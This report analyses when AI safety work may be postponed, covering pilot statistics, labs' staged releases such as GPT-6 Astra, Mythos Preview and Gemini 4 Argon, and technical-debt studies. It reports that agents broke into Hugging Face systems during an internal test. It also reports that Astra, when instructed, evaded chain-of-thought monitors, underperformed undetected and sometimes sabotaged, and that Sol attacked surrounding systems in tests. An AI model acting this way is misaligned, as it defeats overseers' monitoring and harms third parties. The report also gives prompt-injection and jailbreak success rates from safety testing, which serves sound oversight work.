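| 11.0 (GPT-5.2, actual) | 67% | 42% | 27,000 |
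| 1.7 (GPT-5.4, forecast) | 16% | 8% | 176,000 |

A provider can use the same calculation to interpret a pilot in which no failures were detected. Under the statistical rule of three, one can be 95% confident after *n* trials without a failure that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 10,000 conversations with no detected failures, the limit is 30 per 100,000, or 60 per 100,000 if the monitor catches only half of failures. A product with a million conversations a day could stay just under the lower limit and still produce almost 300 failures daily.

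These figures are optimistic for two reasons. They hold only if the people in the pilot resemble later users, but volunteers are probably more careful and less hostile than the public. They also hold only if seeing a failure once is enough to recognise it. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out new kinds more common than about 3 per 100,000. By the same standard, a pilot of 10,000 conversations could rule out only those occurring in more than one conversation in 500. At the real rate of calculator hacking, it would contain three or four cases, which reviewers might well dismiss as oddities.

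Small pilots are therefore a poor way to look for rare failures. The simulation is better because it can replay far more conversations without exposing anyone, although OpenAI says it cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Researchers are developing statistical shortcuts for still rarer events. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately unsafe version of a model, which produces harmful answers more often, to estimate how often the original would produce them. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to look for extreme use of computing resources in 12 models. The estimates varied substantially with the mix of prompts, so a provider relying on one needs to know whose prompts were used.

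### Four conditions for postponing work

Before asking whether a piece of safety work can wait, a provider should check whether a law, a contract or its own promise already fixes the date. If none does, the work may wait when the harm it is meant to prevent meets all four of these conditions:

- **The harm is reversible.** Someone can restore what the affected person lost, at a reasonable cost and soon enough to matter.
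- **Exposure is capped.** The provider has set a maximum number of users or cases and enforces it, usually through staged access.
- **Monitoring would catch the harm.** The provider has estimated how often the harm might occur and what share of cases its monitor would notice, and has checked that the pilot is large enough.
- **Someone can stop the system.** A named person has the authority and the technical means to switch it off, and is on duty while people use it.

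If the harm fails a condition, the provider can do the work first or change the release until the harm meets every condition, for example by removing a feature or adding an undo button. Even if the harm meets them all, the provider still needs to write down which result would end the postponement.

Whether an error can be undone depends on what a system can do as well as on what it gets wrong. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that hidden malicious instructions may make a chatbot produce misleading text, but can make an agent with access to tools leak data or take irreversible actions. A company that could reasonably postpone part of its security testing for a chatbot may have to finish it before giving the same model access to email.

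The cap conflicts with the monitoring condition, because a pilot large enough to reveal a rare failure also exposes more people to it. That may be acceptable when the harm is minor. If the harm is severe, no size of pilot is both safe and informative, so the evidence has to come from outside the pilot.

A weak monitor also lets more harm happen before the provider discovers it. If the monitor catches one harmful event in ten, then on average ten will have happened by the time it catches the first, however rare the harm is. That hardly matters for mistaken refusals, but for leaked medical records it means about ten leaks, nine of which the provider may never find out about.

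Article 60 of the EU AI Act requires a test plan for real-world trials, which must contain much of the same information, including the population, place, duration and monitoring.

### Applying the conditions to six tasks

Most tasks turn out to have a part that has to come first and a part that can wait.

| Task | Before anyone uses the system | Can follow during use |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | All tests of the model and tools about to be released | New tests when the tools or the threats change |
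| Red-teaming | Known attacks, and fixes for the serious ones | The search for new attacks |
| Age checks | Protection for minors, or access for verified adults only | Making the check more accurate and less intrusive |
| Incident reporting | A contact point, a person on duty and a way to switch off | Automation and trend reports |
| Appeals route | A person who can overturn a decision, and notice of how to reach them | Online forms and faster handling |
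| Measuring minor errors | A rough estimate | Precise rates and fine-tuning |

Dangerous-capability tests, which check, for example, whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, should be done before release. The harm is irreversible, a single user could cause it, and that user will try to evade monitoring. Testers can also put the questions to the model themselves, without waiting for real users. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework, had to pass alignment tests and go through a period of restricted use even before the company made it more widely available to its own staff as a coding agent.

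Red-teaming, or attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, can be divided between the period before a pilot and the pilot itself. Anthropic did this with a browser agent that can click and type on websites, which it offered to 1,000 volunteers in August 2025. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports that the company had first run 123 test cases of hidden malicious instructions, which succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. The company also blocked financial sites and some other risky categories, and asked for testers without sensitive setups. It left the discovery of new attacks to the pilot because, it said, internal tests cannot reproduce how people really browse.

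An 11.2% attack success rate is still high for an agent that can delete email or leak data. The pilot clearly met the condition on exposure, but blocking sites and selecting testers only reduced the risk of irreversible harm. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* later reported that attacks in a newer, harder test succeeded between 0% and 0.3% of the time against the company's recent models with all safeguards on. Anthropic trained on some attacks found through real-world monitoring, but also on attacks from automated attackers and outside red-teamers, so it is hard to tell how much the pilot contributed.

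Age checks should not wait for real use, because a provider that does not know which users are children cannot count the harm to them. Teenagers were using Snap's chatbot before the company had produced a risk assessment that satisfied the regulator. OpenAI trained Astra to protect under-18s and tested those protections in six areas, including self-harm and sexual content. OpenAI cautions that these tests use difficult cases and do not show how often problems occur in normal use. A provider can reasonably measure that frequency later, once the protections are working.

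Incident reporting needs to be in place before the pilot starts, because the third and fourth conditions depend on it. If nobody reads the reports, monitoring does not lead to action. For a small pilot, it can be enough to have one person who checks a reporting address every day and has permission to switch the system off without calling a meeting.

An appeals route makes a wrong decision reversible. A family that wrongly loses a housing benefit may lose its home before an appeals process opens six months later, so the route has to exist from the first real case. An agency that is not ready to handle appeals can run the system in the background while staff decide every case without seeing its output, then compare the results.

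Minor errors, such as refusing a harmless request or giving a clumsy answer, easily meet all four conditions. Developers also learn more from real use about these errors than about any other kind, because users notice and report them in large numbers.

### The objection that users become test subjects

When a provider postpones safety work, its users become part of the test, and most of them never agreed to that. Patients in a drug trial know they are in one, and the drug has already been tested in a laboratory. Users of a preview have at most seen a label saying it is a preview, and someone who receives an email written by an agent may not have seen the label.

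One reply is that every new technology is an experiment on its users, whatever the label. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, argues that prediction cannot deal with the unknowns in technologies that may change society. He proposes treating their introduction as a social experiment and judging it by conditions drawn from medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and treating them justly. On this view, a product that has lost its beta label and been declared finished is still an experiment, but one that is harder to recognize and perhaps no longer has the cap and the extra monitoring.

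The reply is convincing about failures that nobody could have found beforehand, but it does not excuse skipping tests that a provider could have run without users. A drug company must still do its laboratory work even though only a trial will reveal every side effect. The four conditions above also deal almost entirely with avoiding harm, and do not address who agreed to the risk or who bears it. Anthropic's browser pilot handled consent better than most previews, since its testers joined a waitlist after reading about the attacks. Consent is much weaker when a company switches on a preview by default for all its customers.

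EU law largely accepts the objection for real-world tests of high-risk systems, so it requires consent. Under Article 61, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, people must consent freely after learning about the nature and aims of the test and any inconvenience it may cause them. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. But someone who depends on a benefit may not feel free to refuse a request from the agency that pays it. An agency that wants real consent has to let people have a human official make the decision instead, without a penalty or a longer wait.

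## How AI laboratories release models in stages

Several AI laboratories have written policies on what they must finish before a model reaches its next group of users. These policies deal with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and mostly leave it to law and contract to cover privacy, consumer harm and appeals. Most set capability thresholds. If tests show that a model has crossed one, the company must have matching safeguards before it goes further. The policies differ most on whether going further means more training, use by the company's own staff, or release.

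### What has to come before each stage

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model rated High makes an existing route to severe harm much easier. Harm counts as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A model rated Critical creates an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys a High model. It must also have safeguards while it develops a Critical model, even if it doesn't plan to release it.

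The framework applies to "any new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a threshold and that existing safeguards do not already cover. Its examples include important agents that only OpenAI's staff use. It makes no exception for previews, so calling a release a preview does not postpone any of the safety work the framework requires.

A small release may still need fewer safeguards than a large one. OpenAI counts "trust-based access" as a type of safeguard, so it can argue that the people it admits will not misuse the model. This makes sense for a vetted group, but it also lets OpenAI satisfy its policy by choosing users carefully while a filter is unfinished. The filter then becomes necessary only when access widens.

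OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), for models that fall under the EU AI Act. The two documents overlap but may define catastrophic risk differently, so anyone checking a release in Europe needs both.

The other four developers set their boundaries in different places. The table below uses Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as rewritten in February 2026, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025, Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 and xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so judging a particular release requires the version in force when it came out. A "safety case" is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

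| Developer | Before internal use | Before limited outside access | Before general availability | Does a preview count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At High cyber capability, safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use; at Critical, safeguards during development | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe risk, which can include vetting users | The same standard, applied to a larger and less trusted group | Yes |
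| Anthropic | Regular risk reports, which also cover important internal models | No separate standard | A published account of how a much more capable model changes the risk analysis | In practice, yes: it published a system card for the invitation-only Mythos Preview |
| Google DeepMind | A safety case before large-scale use of models that reach critical levels in AI research | A safety case before an external launch, once a model reaches a critical level | The same | Probably, because a preview for outsiders is an external launch |
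| Meta | High-risk models stay with a core research team; development stops at critical risk | No release of a high-risk model until mitigations lower the risk | The same | The trigger is "release" |
| xAI | The main tests concern deployment | Trusted parties may get fuller functionality | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | The trigger is "deployment" |

The wording matters most in Google's case. The February 2025 version of its framework required approval of the safety case before "general availability deployment", so Google could have opened a preview to millions of people before approving the safety case. The later version refers to external launches, which makes the requirement harder to avoid.

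Anthropic loosened its commitments. Before 2026, its policy barred it from training or deploying models beyond certain capability levels without matching safeguards. The rewritten policy turned the strictest measures into recommendations for the whole industry and committed Anthropic to publishing risk reports and a safety roadmap. Anthropic can still hold a model back, but doing so is now mostly voluntary.

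*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible demands do not fully explain the low scores. Most of the policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a company kept its word.

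The scores measure only written policies, and a company could behave better or worse than its policy. Anthropic has also since replaced the version that scored 34%. Vague wording still matters legally, because California can fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Companies have a reason to keep their policies vague, since a policy with few commitments is harder to violate.

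### Risks before anyone outside has access

OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 suggests that risk does not always grow with the number of users, although a policy built around release assumes it does. During an internal test of hacking skills called ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was running some of its most dangerous tests, including this one, without the safeguards it used on its products. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), later tests indicated that the product safeguards in place at the time would have prevented the break-in.

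OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains part of the gap. The company had mainly monitored internal use of frontier models and the largest training runs, not every run in which a model could use tools. It has since extended monitoring to all training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. That increase is large enough to explain why a developer might postpone monitoring.

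Responses under the August rules were also slow compared with the speed of software. OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flagged worrying activity. If the alert concerned a critical security boundary, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. An agent might therefore keep working for an hour. By November OpenAI could stop a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞. The same report describes an automatic stop if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. The automatic stop probably matters more than the 35-second one, because staff do not have to judge an alert first.

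OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides safety work into three stages: containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. OpenAI had gone further in principle two months earlier in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns by trial and reward). OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework that would turn the practice into rules.

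Other companies have also left gaps in safety testing before internal use. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers whether outside safety tests came before or after broad internal use. One answered that it had completed the outside tests on situational awareness, scheming and cyberattacks beforehand, while another had completed its outside tests only afterwards. In 2026 Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before giving its staff wide access to an early version of Mythos Preview. A day is enough to catch blatant misbehaviour, but probably not the kind that appears only in long tasks.

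### Restricted and public previews

Developers use the word "preview" for two nearly opposite practices. In a restricted preview, such as Claude Mythos Preview, the developer limits access until certain safeguards exist. In a public preview, such as ChatGPT in 2022, the developer gives everyone access before those safeguards exist, although ChatGPT launched with some safeguards already working.

A developer that releases a model as a restricted preview still has to finish the missing safeguard before wide release, a deadline that a public preview removes. The developer has a reason to finish it, at least while it wants to sell the model widely, because it can't earn revenue from most customers until it does.

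OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which generates images from written descriptions, was an early restricted preview. In April 2022 OpenAI admitted about 400 people, roughly half of them its own employees, and put everyone else on a waiting list. It worried about explicit and deceptive images, and at first asked users not to share realistic faces. In May it began admitting up to 1,000 people a week. It reported at the time that fewer than 0.05% of downloaded or shared images had been flagged as possible violations, and that reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those flags.

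OpenAI invited a million people from the waiting list in July and abolished the list in September. It improved its filters over this period, and allowed users to upload photographs of faces only after it had strengthened its detection of misuse. But it had not published the standard its safeguards had to meet before any of these steps. It dropped the waiting list about a month after Stability AI published a rival model that anyone could download. As with GPT-2, it is hard to tell how much OpenAI widened access because its safeguards were ready and how much because waiting no longer made sense.

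### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave access to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were meant to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable one.

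Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required this restriction. The company showed good judgement in restricting the model anyway, but the policy has a gap because it permits the general release of a model that Anthropic itself considers too risky to release.

Anthropic made wider access conditional on safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous output. It planned to try them first on a less capable model, where a failure would matter less. This is a better way to learn from real use than most previews offer, because users are not exposed to an immature safeguard and the most dangerous model at the same time. The announcement gave no figure for how well the safeguards had to work, so outsiders have to rely on the company's own view that it had met its condition when it released a Mythos-class model to the public in June, about two months after the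 restricted launch.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model Astra had Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

Astra made the least finished part of OpenAI's policy relevant. At the Critical level, the *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, but the framework did not include them. A 2025 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already pointed out this omission. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

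OpenAI slowed down without halting everything. It had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, and let other work resume once that work met the new security requirements. On 18 August it described the revision of its framework as still to come. On 1 September it declared that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI did not announce a new version of the framework in that statement or in the safety overview at launch.

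OpenAI can fairly reply that it did the essential work. It described the new safeguards in public and tested them before release, and the framework allows development to continue once the company has specified what is needed. But it had not produced a general standard, written before the results were in, that others could use to judge Astra. Of the six outcomes of a postponed obligation, "met in weaker form" fits best.

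The tests show both why OpenAI was worried and how much the safeguards had improved. In one benchmark, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In another test, it built an attack that ran commands on a computer after the browser opened a file. But Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests that tempted a model to attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task, Sol tried to do so in 56% of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

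A refusal rate of 91.5% still leaves a model vulnerable to repeated jailbreak attempts. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the probability of getting past the refusals at least once in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.915²⁰, or about 83%. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone. The company also has classifiers and account monitoring to catch what the refusals miss.

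Another layer, the monitoring of Astra's chain of thought (its written reasoning), had become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) admits that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform in evaluations without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that these results come mainly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol overall. Still, the company extended this kind of monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools just as it found the monitoring less dependable.

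OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in the Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would follow "in the coming days". Semafor described the early restriction as a chance for businesses to fix vulnerabilities. A few days is very little time for a company to find a flaw, write a patch and get its customers to install it.

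A separate restriction probably mattered more. Customers could use Astra for ordinary work, but OpenAI limited its most advanced and dangerous cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend access later to defenders through another programme, Daybreak Blue. OpenAI expected the safeguards to block some legitimate work at first and planned to loosen them as it learned more. Starting too strict and relaxing later is the right order when blocking legitimate work is annoying but allowing misuse could be catastrophic.

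Access can also widen without new customers. On 29 September OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. Such agents can do things that a chatbot waiting for questions cannot. OpenAI's framework treats a significant new feature as a new deployment if it means the earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply, but the company itself decides whether they still do.

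### GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI decided not to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The new model "didn't quite meet the bar", as CBS News quoted in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. This is the best evidence that a laboratory's own release standard can stop a product, because OpenAI gave up a launch it could presumably have made. The quotation does not identify the standard, though, and "quite" suggests a judgement that the model fell slightly short more than a failure to meet a fixed threshold.

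Two days later, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the first users were trusted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program.

Zorz (2026) explained in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* that these defenders received Argon without its cyber guardrails. A model that refuses to discuss attacks is of little use to someone defending a hospital network. Google relied on vetting the defenders instead of on the guardrails. The risk then lies in the vetting and in the defenders' own security, since a thief who steals one account gets the model without guardrails.

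Kanchwala reported in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* that Google planned to open Argon next to paying developers and to subscribers of AI Ultra, its most expensive consumer plan, but had not confirmed a general launch date. The order shows customers which groups will get access before them, but it doesn't specify an exit condition that must be met before the next group gets access.

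Google documented the restricted stage at length. Its October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), covers the Fairwind Program, monitoring after launch, independent external tests and the possibility that the model deliberately underperforms in evaluations. Dragan and Popa (2026) presented Google's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October, about two weeks after the first defenders got access.

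### Anthropic's pause on general release

In November 2026, Anthropic made restricted release the default for its new frontier models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had paused general release until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

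The pause puts the safeguard before the release, and that order separates a restricted preview from a public one. It also casts some doubt on the June decision to open a Mythos-class model to everyone. Anthropic may have been right that its filters were adequate for that model and still have concluded that they would be inadequate for the next. But five months is a short time for filters to become inadequate, which suggests that a developer should reassess them with each new model, even if the filters themselves haven't changed.

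Amodei's condition, "until the filters improve", has the same weakness as most of the others. It doesn't specify how much the filters must improve, and only Anthropic can say when they have.

| Release | First users | Condition for wider access | Met before access widened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (2022) | About 400 employees, researchers, artists and others | Better filters, with no pass mark | In part; rivals had also launched |
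| Claude Mythos Preview | Partners that maintain important software | Safeguards that block the most dangerous output | Yes, in Anthropic's judgement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Daybreak Access organisations | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Yes, in OpenAI's judgement |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Nobody outside OpenAI at the time of the decision | OpenAI's release bar | No, and OpenAI withheld it |
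| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted cyber defenders | An order of groups, with no general launch date | Open at launch |
| Anthropic's next frontier models | No general release | Better misuse filters | Open |

### Who gets the head start, and who judges the conditions

Restricted previews give an advantage to those with access. A bank that can search its own software for vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview becomes safer than a rival that cannot, and its engineers learn to work with a stronger model months earlier. OpenAI's 2022 document on the risks of DALL-E 2 acknowledged that access to an exclusive product could have real commercial value. The advantage tends to go to large companies, because they already have contracts with the laboratory and run the systems it most wants to protect.

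The laboratories reply that defenders need access first. If a laboratory gives everyone a model that can find unknown flaws at the same time, attackers can begin at once, while defenders still have to write and distribute patches. Flaws in shared software also affect many people besides the partner that finds them. According to Kovacs, Google said that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide. A fix for such a flaw protects patients even at hospitals that have never dealt with Google.

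This is a good reply for work on shared software, and it supports admitting volunteer maintainers of open-source code as well as large firms. The reply is much weaker when partners use the model to improve their own products. A laboratory could answer most of the criticism by publishing how it chooses partners and limiting them to defensive work. The 2021 proposal to have a neutral board choose who gets early access would go further, but none of the five developers has adopted it.

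The complaint that developers judge their own conditions is harder to answer. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a decision, which the company's leaders can reject. A board committee oversees them. OpenAI promises independent tests of dangerous capabilities only if it decides a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". Other companies often have less oversight. In the comparison by Stelling and colleagues, seven of the twelve policies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

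The people who make these judgments can change too. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July, just before the decisions on Astra. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders should be able to know whether someone independent of the product launch checked the safeguards without having to settle such a dispute.

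OpenAI can defend itself by citing its decisions to publish the unfavourable findings on Astra's monitorability alongside the favourable ones, accept weeks of delay, and withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. A company that only wanted to appear careful would probably not have done all of this. These decisions are evidence of good faith in 2026, but they do not commit OpenAI to acting the same way in a later year when a competitor is ahead.

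OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These limits are sensible, and the clause has some logic, since withholding a model prevents less harm when a similar one is already available. But Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and they warn that standards across the industry could fall together. Each company could follow its own policy at every step while the safeguards required before release became weaker.

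## Recording postponed work, and what studies of technical debt show

A company that launches a product before finishing its safety work needs a record of what remains to be done. The best evidence on what happens to such records comes from ordinary software, where developers often leave a note in the code when they take a shortcut. These notes stay in a project's history for years, so researchers can check what became of each one. Safety promises are much harder to follow up because companies scatter them over policies, contracts and blog posts.

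### Shortcuts that developers admit

In 1992 the programmer Ward Cunningham compared shipping code that is "not quite right" to taking out a loan. The team releases its product sooner, but until it rewrites the code, every change takes longer because developers have to work around the flaw. That extra work is the interest, and the rewrite repays the principal. Engineers now call the whole burden technical debt.

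Self-admitted technical debt is technical debt that developers acknowledge in writing, usually in a code comment (text that the computer ignores). Many of these comments begin with "TODO", "FIXME" or "HACK". *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?* (Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta, 2018) quotes one from the web server Tomcat: "TODO: Remove this before release". The developer who wrote it knew about the problem and set a deadline, but the release could still go ahead if everyone forgot the comment. A postponed safety obligation often starts the same way, with a written admission but no mechanism to make anyone act on it.

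### How much admitted debt disappears

Potdar and Shihab began this research in 2014 with four large open-source projects, including Eclipse and Chromium OS. They read 101,762 code comments and identified 62 phrasings that developers used to admit technical debt, as Chowdhury, Kidwai and Asaduzzaman (2024) recount in *Evidence is All We Need*. Between 2.4% and 31% of a project's files contained such comments. Depending on the project, 26.3% to 63.5% of the debt later disappeared. Experienced developers introduced most of it, and the amount did not correlate with time pressure.

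Bavota and Russo repeated the study on 159 projects and found an average of 51 admitted debts in each. The total grew over time because developers added new debts without fixing old ones. The debts they did fix lasted more than 1,000 commits on average. A commit is a saved set of changes, and 1,000 of them might take a few months in a busy project or many years in a quiet one.

Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues studied five open-source projects in *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*. Developers had removed between 40.5% and 90.6% of the self-admitted debt, and its median lifetime ranged from 18 to 172 days. The person who removed a debt was usually the one who had introduced it.

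Chowdhury and colleagues found a much lower removal rate. They traced the history of 774,051 methods (small named units of code) in 49 projects. In methods at least two years old, developers had never removed about 61% of the admitted debts. Of the debts they did remove, one in five had lasted more than 1,000 days.

The studies disagree partly because they count removal differently. Earlier studies overstated removal because they counted a debt as gone whenever its method was no longer in the same place, even if a developer had only renamed or moved the method. Chowdhury and colleagues could follow methods through such changes, but they probably understate removal. Their sample seems to include only methods that still existed when they took it, which would leave out every debt that disappeared with deleted code.

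### Why a deleted comment need not mean finished work

Zampetti and colleagues re-examined the five projects that Maldonado's team had studied to find out what happened to the code when each comment disappeared. They excluded comments that developers had only moved or reworded, which left 1,691 removals. The table matches their counts to the six outcomes of a postponed obligation.

| What happened to the code | Removals | Closest outcome |
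|---|---|---|
| Developers deleted the whole class (a group of methods) | 500 (30%) | Ended with the product |
| Developers deleted the method | 236 (14%) | Mostly ended with the product |
| The method stayed the same | 176 (10%) | Dropped, reclassified, or already met elsewhere |
| Developers changed the method | 779 (46%) | Met late or in weaker form, unless the change had another purpose |

According to the study's summary, 20% to 50% of removals were accidental, meaning that the comment disappeared because developers deleted the class or method containing it. The detailed counts give a somewhat higher range, from 25% in the Camel project to about 60% in Log4j and Tomcat.

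A high removal rate can therefore hide a low repayment rate. In this dataset, 2,243 of 3,727 admitted debts (60%) seemed to disappear. Of the 1,983 disappearances that concerned a particular method, only 779 (39%) were real removals in which the code also changed. If the same share held for the rest, developers changed the code for about 24% of all admitted debts. The true repayment rate could be lower, because some changes had nothing to do with the debt, or a little higher, because deleting bad code is sometimes the right repair.

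Developers also left little record of removing the debt, acknowledging it in the commit message for only about 8% of removals. The researchers found these messages by comparing their wording with the deleted comment, so they may have missed some, but probably not enough to change this finding.

A Tomcat developer deleted a TODO with the message "Remove completed TODOs" but left the method as it was. Zampetti and colleagues had to search older commits to find that someone had probably done the work earlier. In another project, Gerrit, a developer deleted a request for a better sorting method, also without changing the code, after deciding that the existing method was reasonable.

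### Flaws that a scanner finds

Developers do not admit every shortcut, so some researchers use programs that scan code for known kinds of flaw. Zabardast, Bennin and Gonzalez Huerta (2020), in *Further Investigation of the Survivability of Code Technical Debt Items*, analysed 133,670 flaws in 31 open-source systems and two commercial ones. They concluded that companies remove flaws faster than open-source projects do.

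That conclusion is based on one company. Among flaws that developers eventually removed, the median lifetime was 43 days at the first company, where the team made a point of writing clean code, 580 days at the second, and 398 days in open source. The two companies differ more from each other than the second does from open source, which suggests that a team's habits affect how quickly it removes flaws more than whether it works for profit.

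Security vulnerabilities lasted at least as long as other flaws. After 100 days, an estimated 99% of vulnerabilities and 92% of bugs remained in the open-source systems. At the first company, 23% of vulnerabilities and 18% of bugs remained.

The second company's developers used the same scanner during the last year of the study, mainly to keep new flaws out. The flaws that got in during that year lasted about as long as earlier ones, so listing flaws evidently did not get them fixed sooner.

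### Whether admitted debt leads to defects

Early studies found no clear relationship between admitted debt and software quality. In *Examining the impact of self-admitted technical debt on software quality*, Wehaibi and colleagues found that files with admitted debt had more defects in some projects and fewer in others. Bavota and Russo found no correlation between admitted debt and measures of code quality such as complexity and readability.

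Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that whole files were too large a unit to show an effect, so they compared individual methods. They counted a method as defective if any later commit had a word such as "bug" or "fix". By that measure, 39.6% of methods that began with admitted debt were defective, against 21.3% of methods that never had any. A stricter definition lowered the figures to 1.2% and 0.46%, but the rate was still higher for methods that began with debt.

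This is reasonable evidence that admitted debt marks code where bugs are more likely, but it does not show that the debt causes them. About 60% of the methods with admitted debt had more than ten lines, compared with 20% of the others, and the comparison of bug rates includes methods of all sizes. Long, complicated methods tend to have both more bugs and more comments admitting debt. A list of admitted shortcuts is useful for deciding where to look, but its length is a poor guide to how much harm to expect.

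### AI products and code written by AI

Software built on language models has a similar record. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared 159 language-model projects with 159 older machine-learning projects and 159 projects of other kinds. Developers had removed 49.1% of the admitted debt in the language-model projects, 53.9% in the machine-learning projects and 55.8% in the others. The median lifetime of the debt was 553 days in the language-model projects, 401 days in the machine-learning projects and 776 days in the others.

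The small differences between the groups mean little. The language-model projects were younger, so their developers had had less time to make repairs. Also, when the researchers checked 377 comments from these projects by hand, 44% of those their software had flagged as admitted debt were not.

Selvanayagam and colleagues also report that developers removed only 4.2% of the *first* debts in language-model files. They infer that early shortcuts become permanent because later code depends on them. Their explanation is plausible, but the 4.2% figure is hard to reconcile with the overall removal rate. If both figures count the same comments, developers must have removed about 82% of all later debts in those files. The gap is so wide that differences in measurement may explain part of it.

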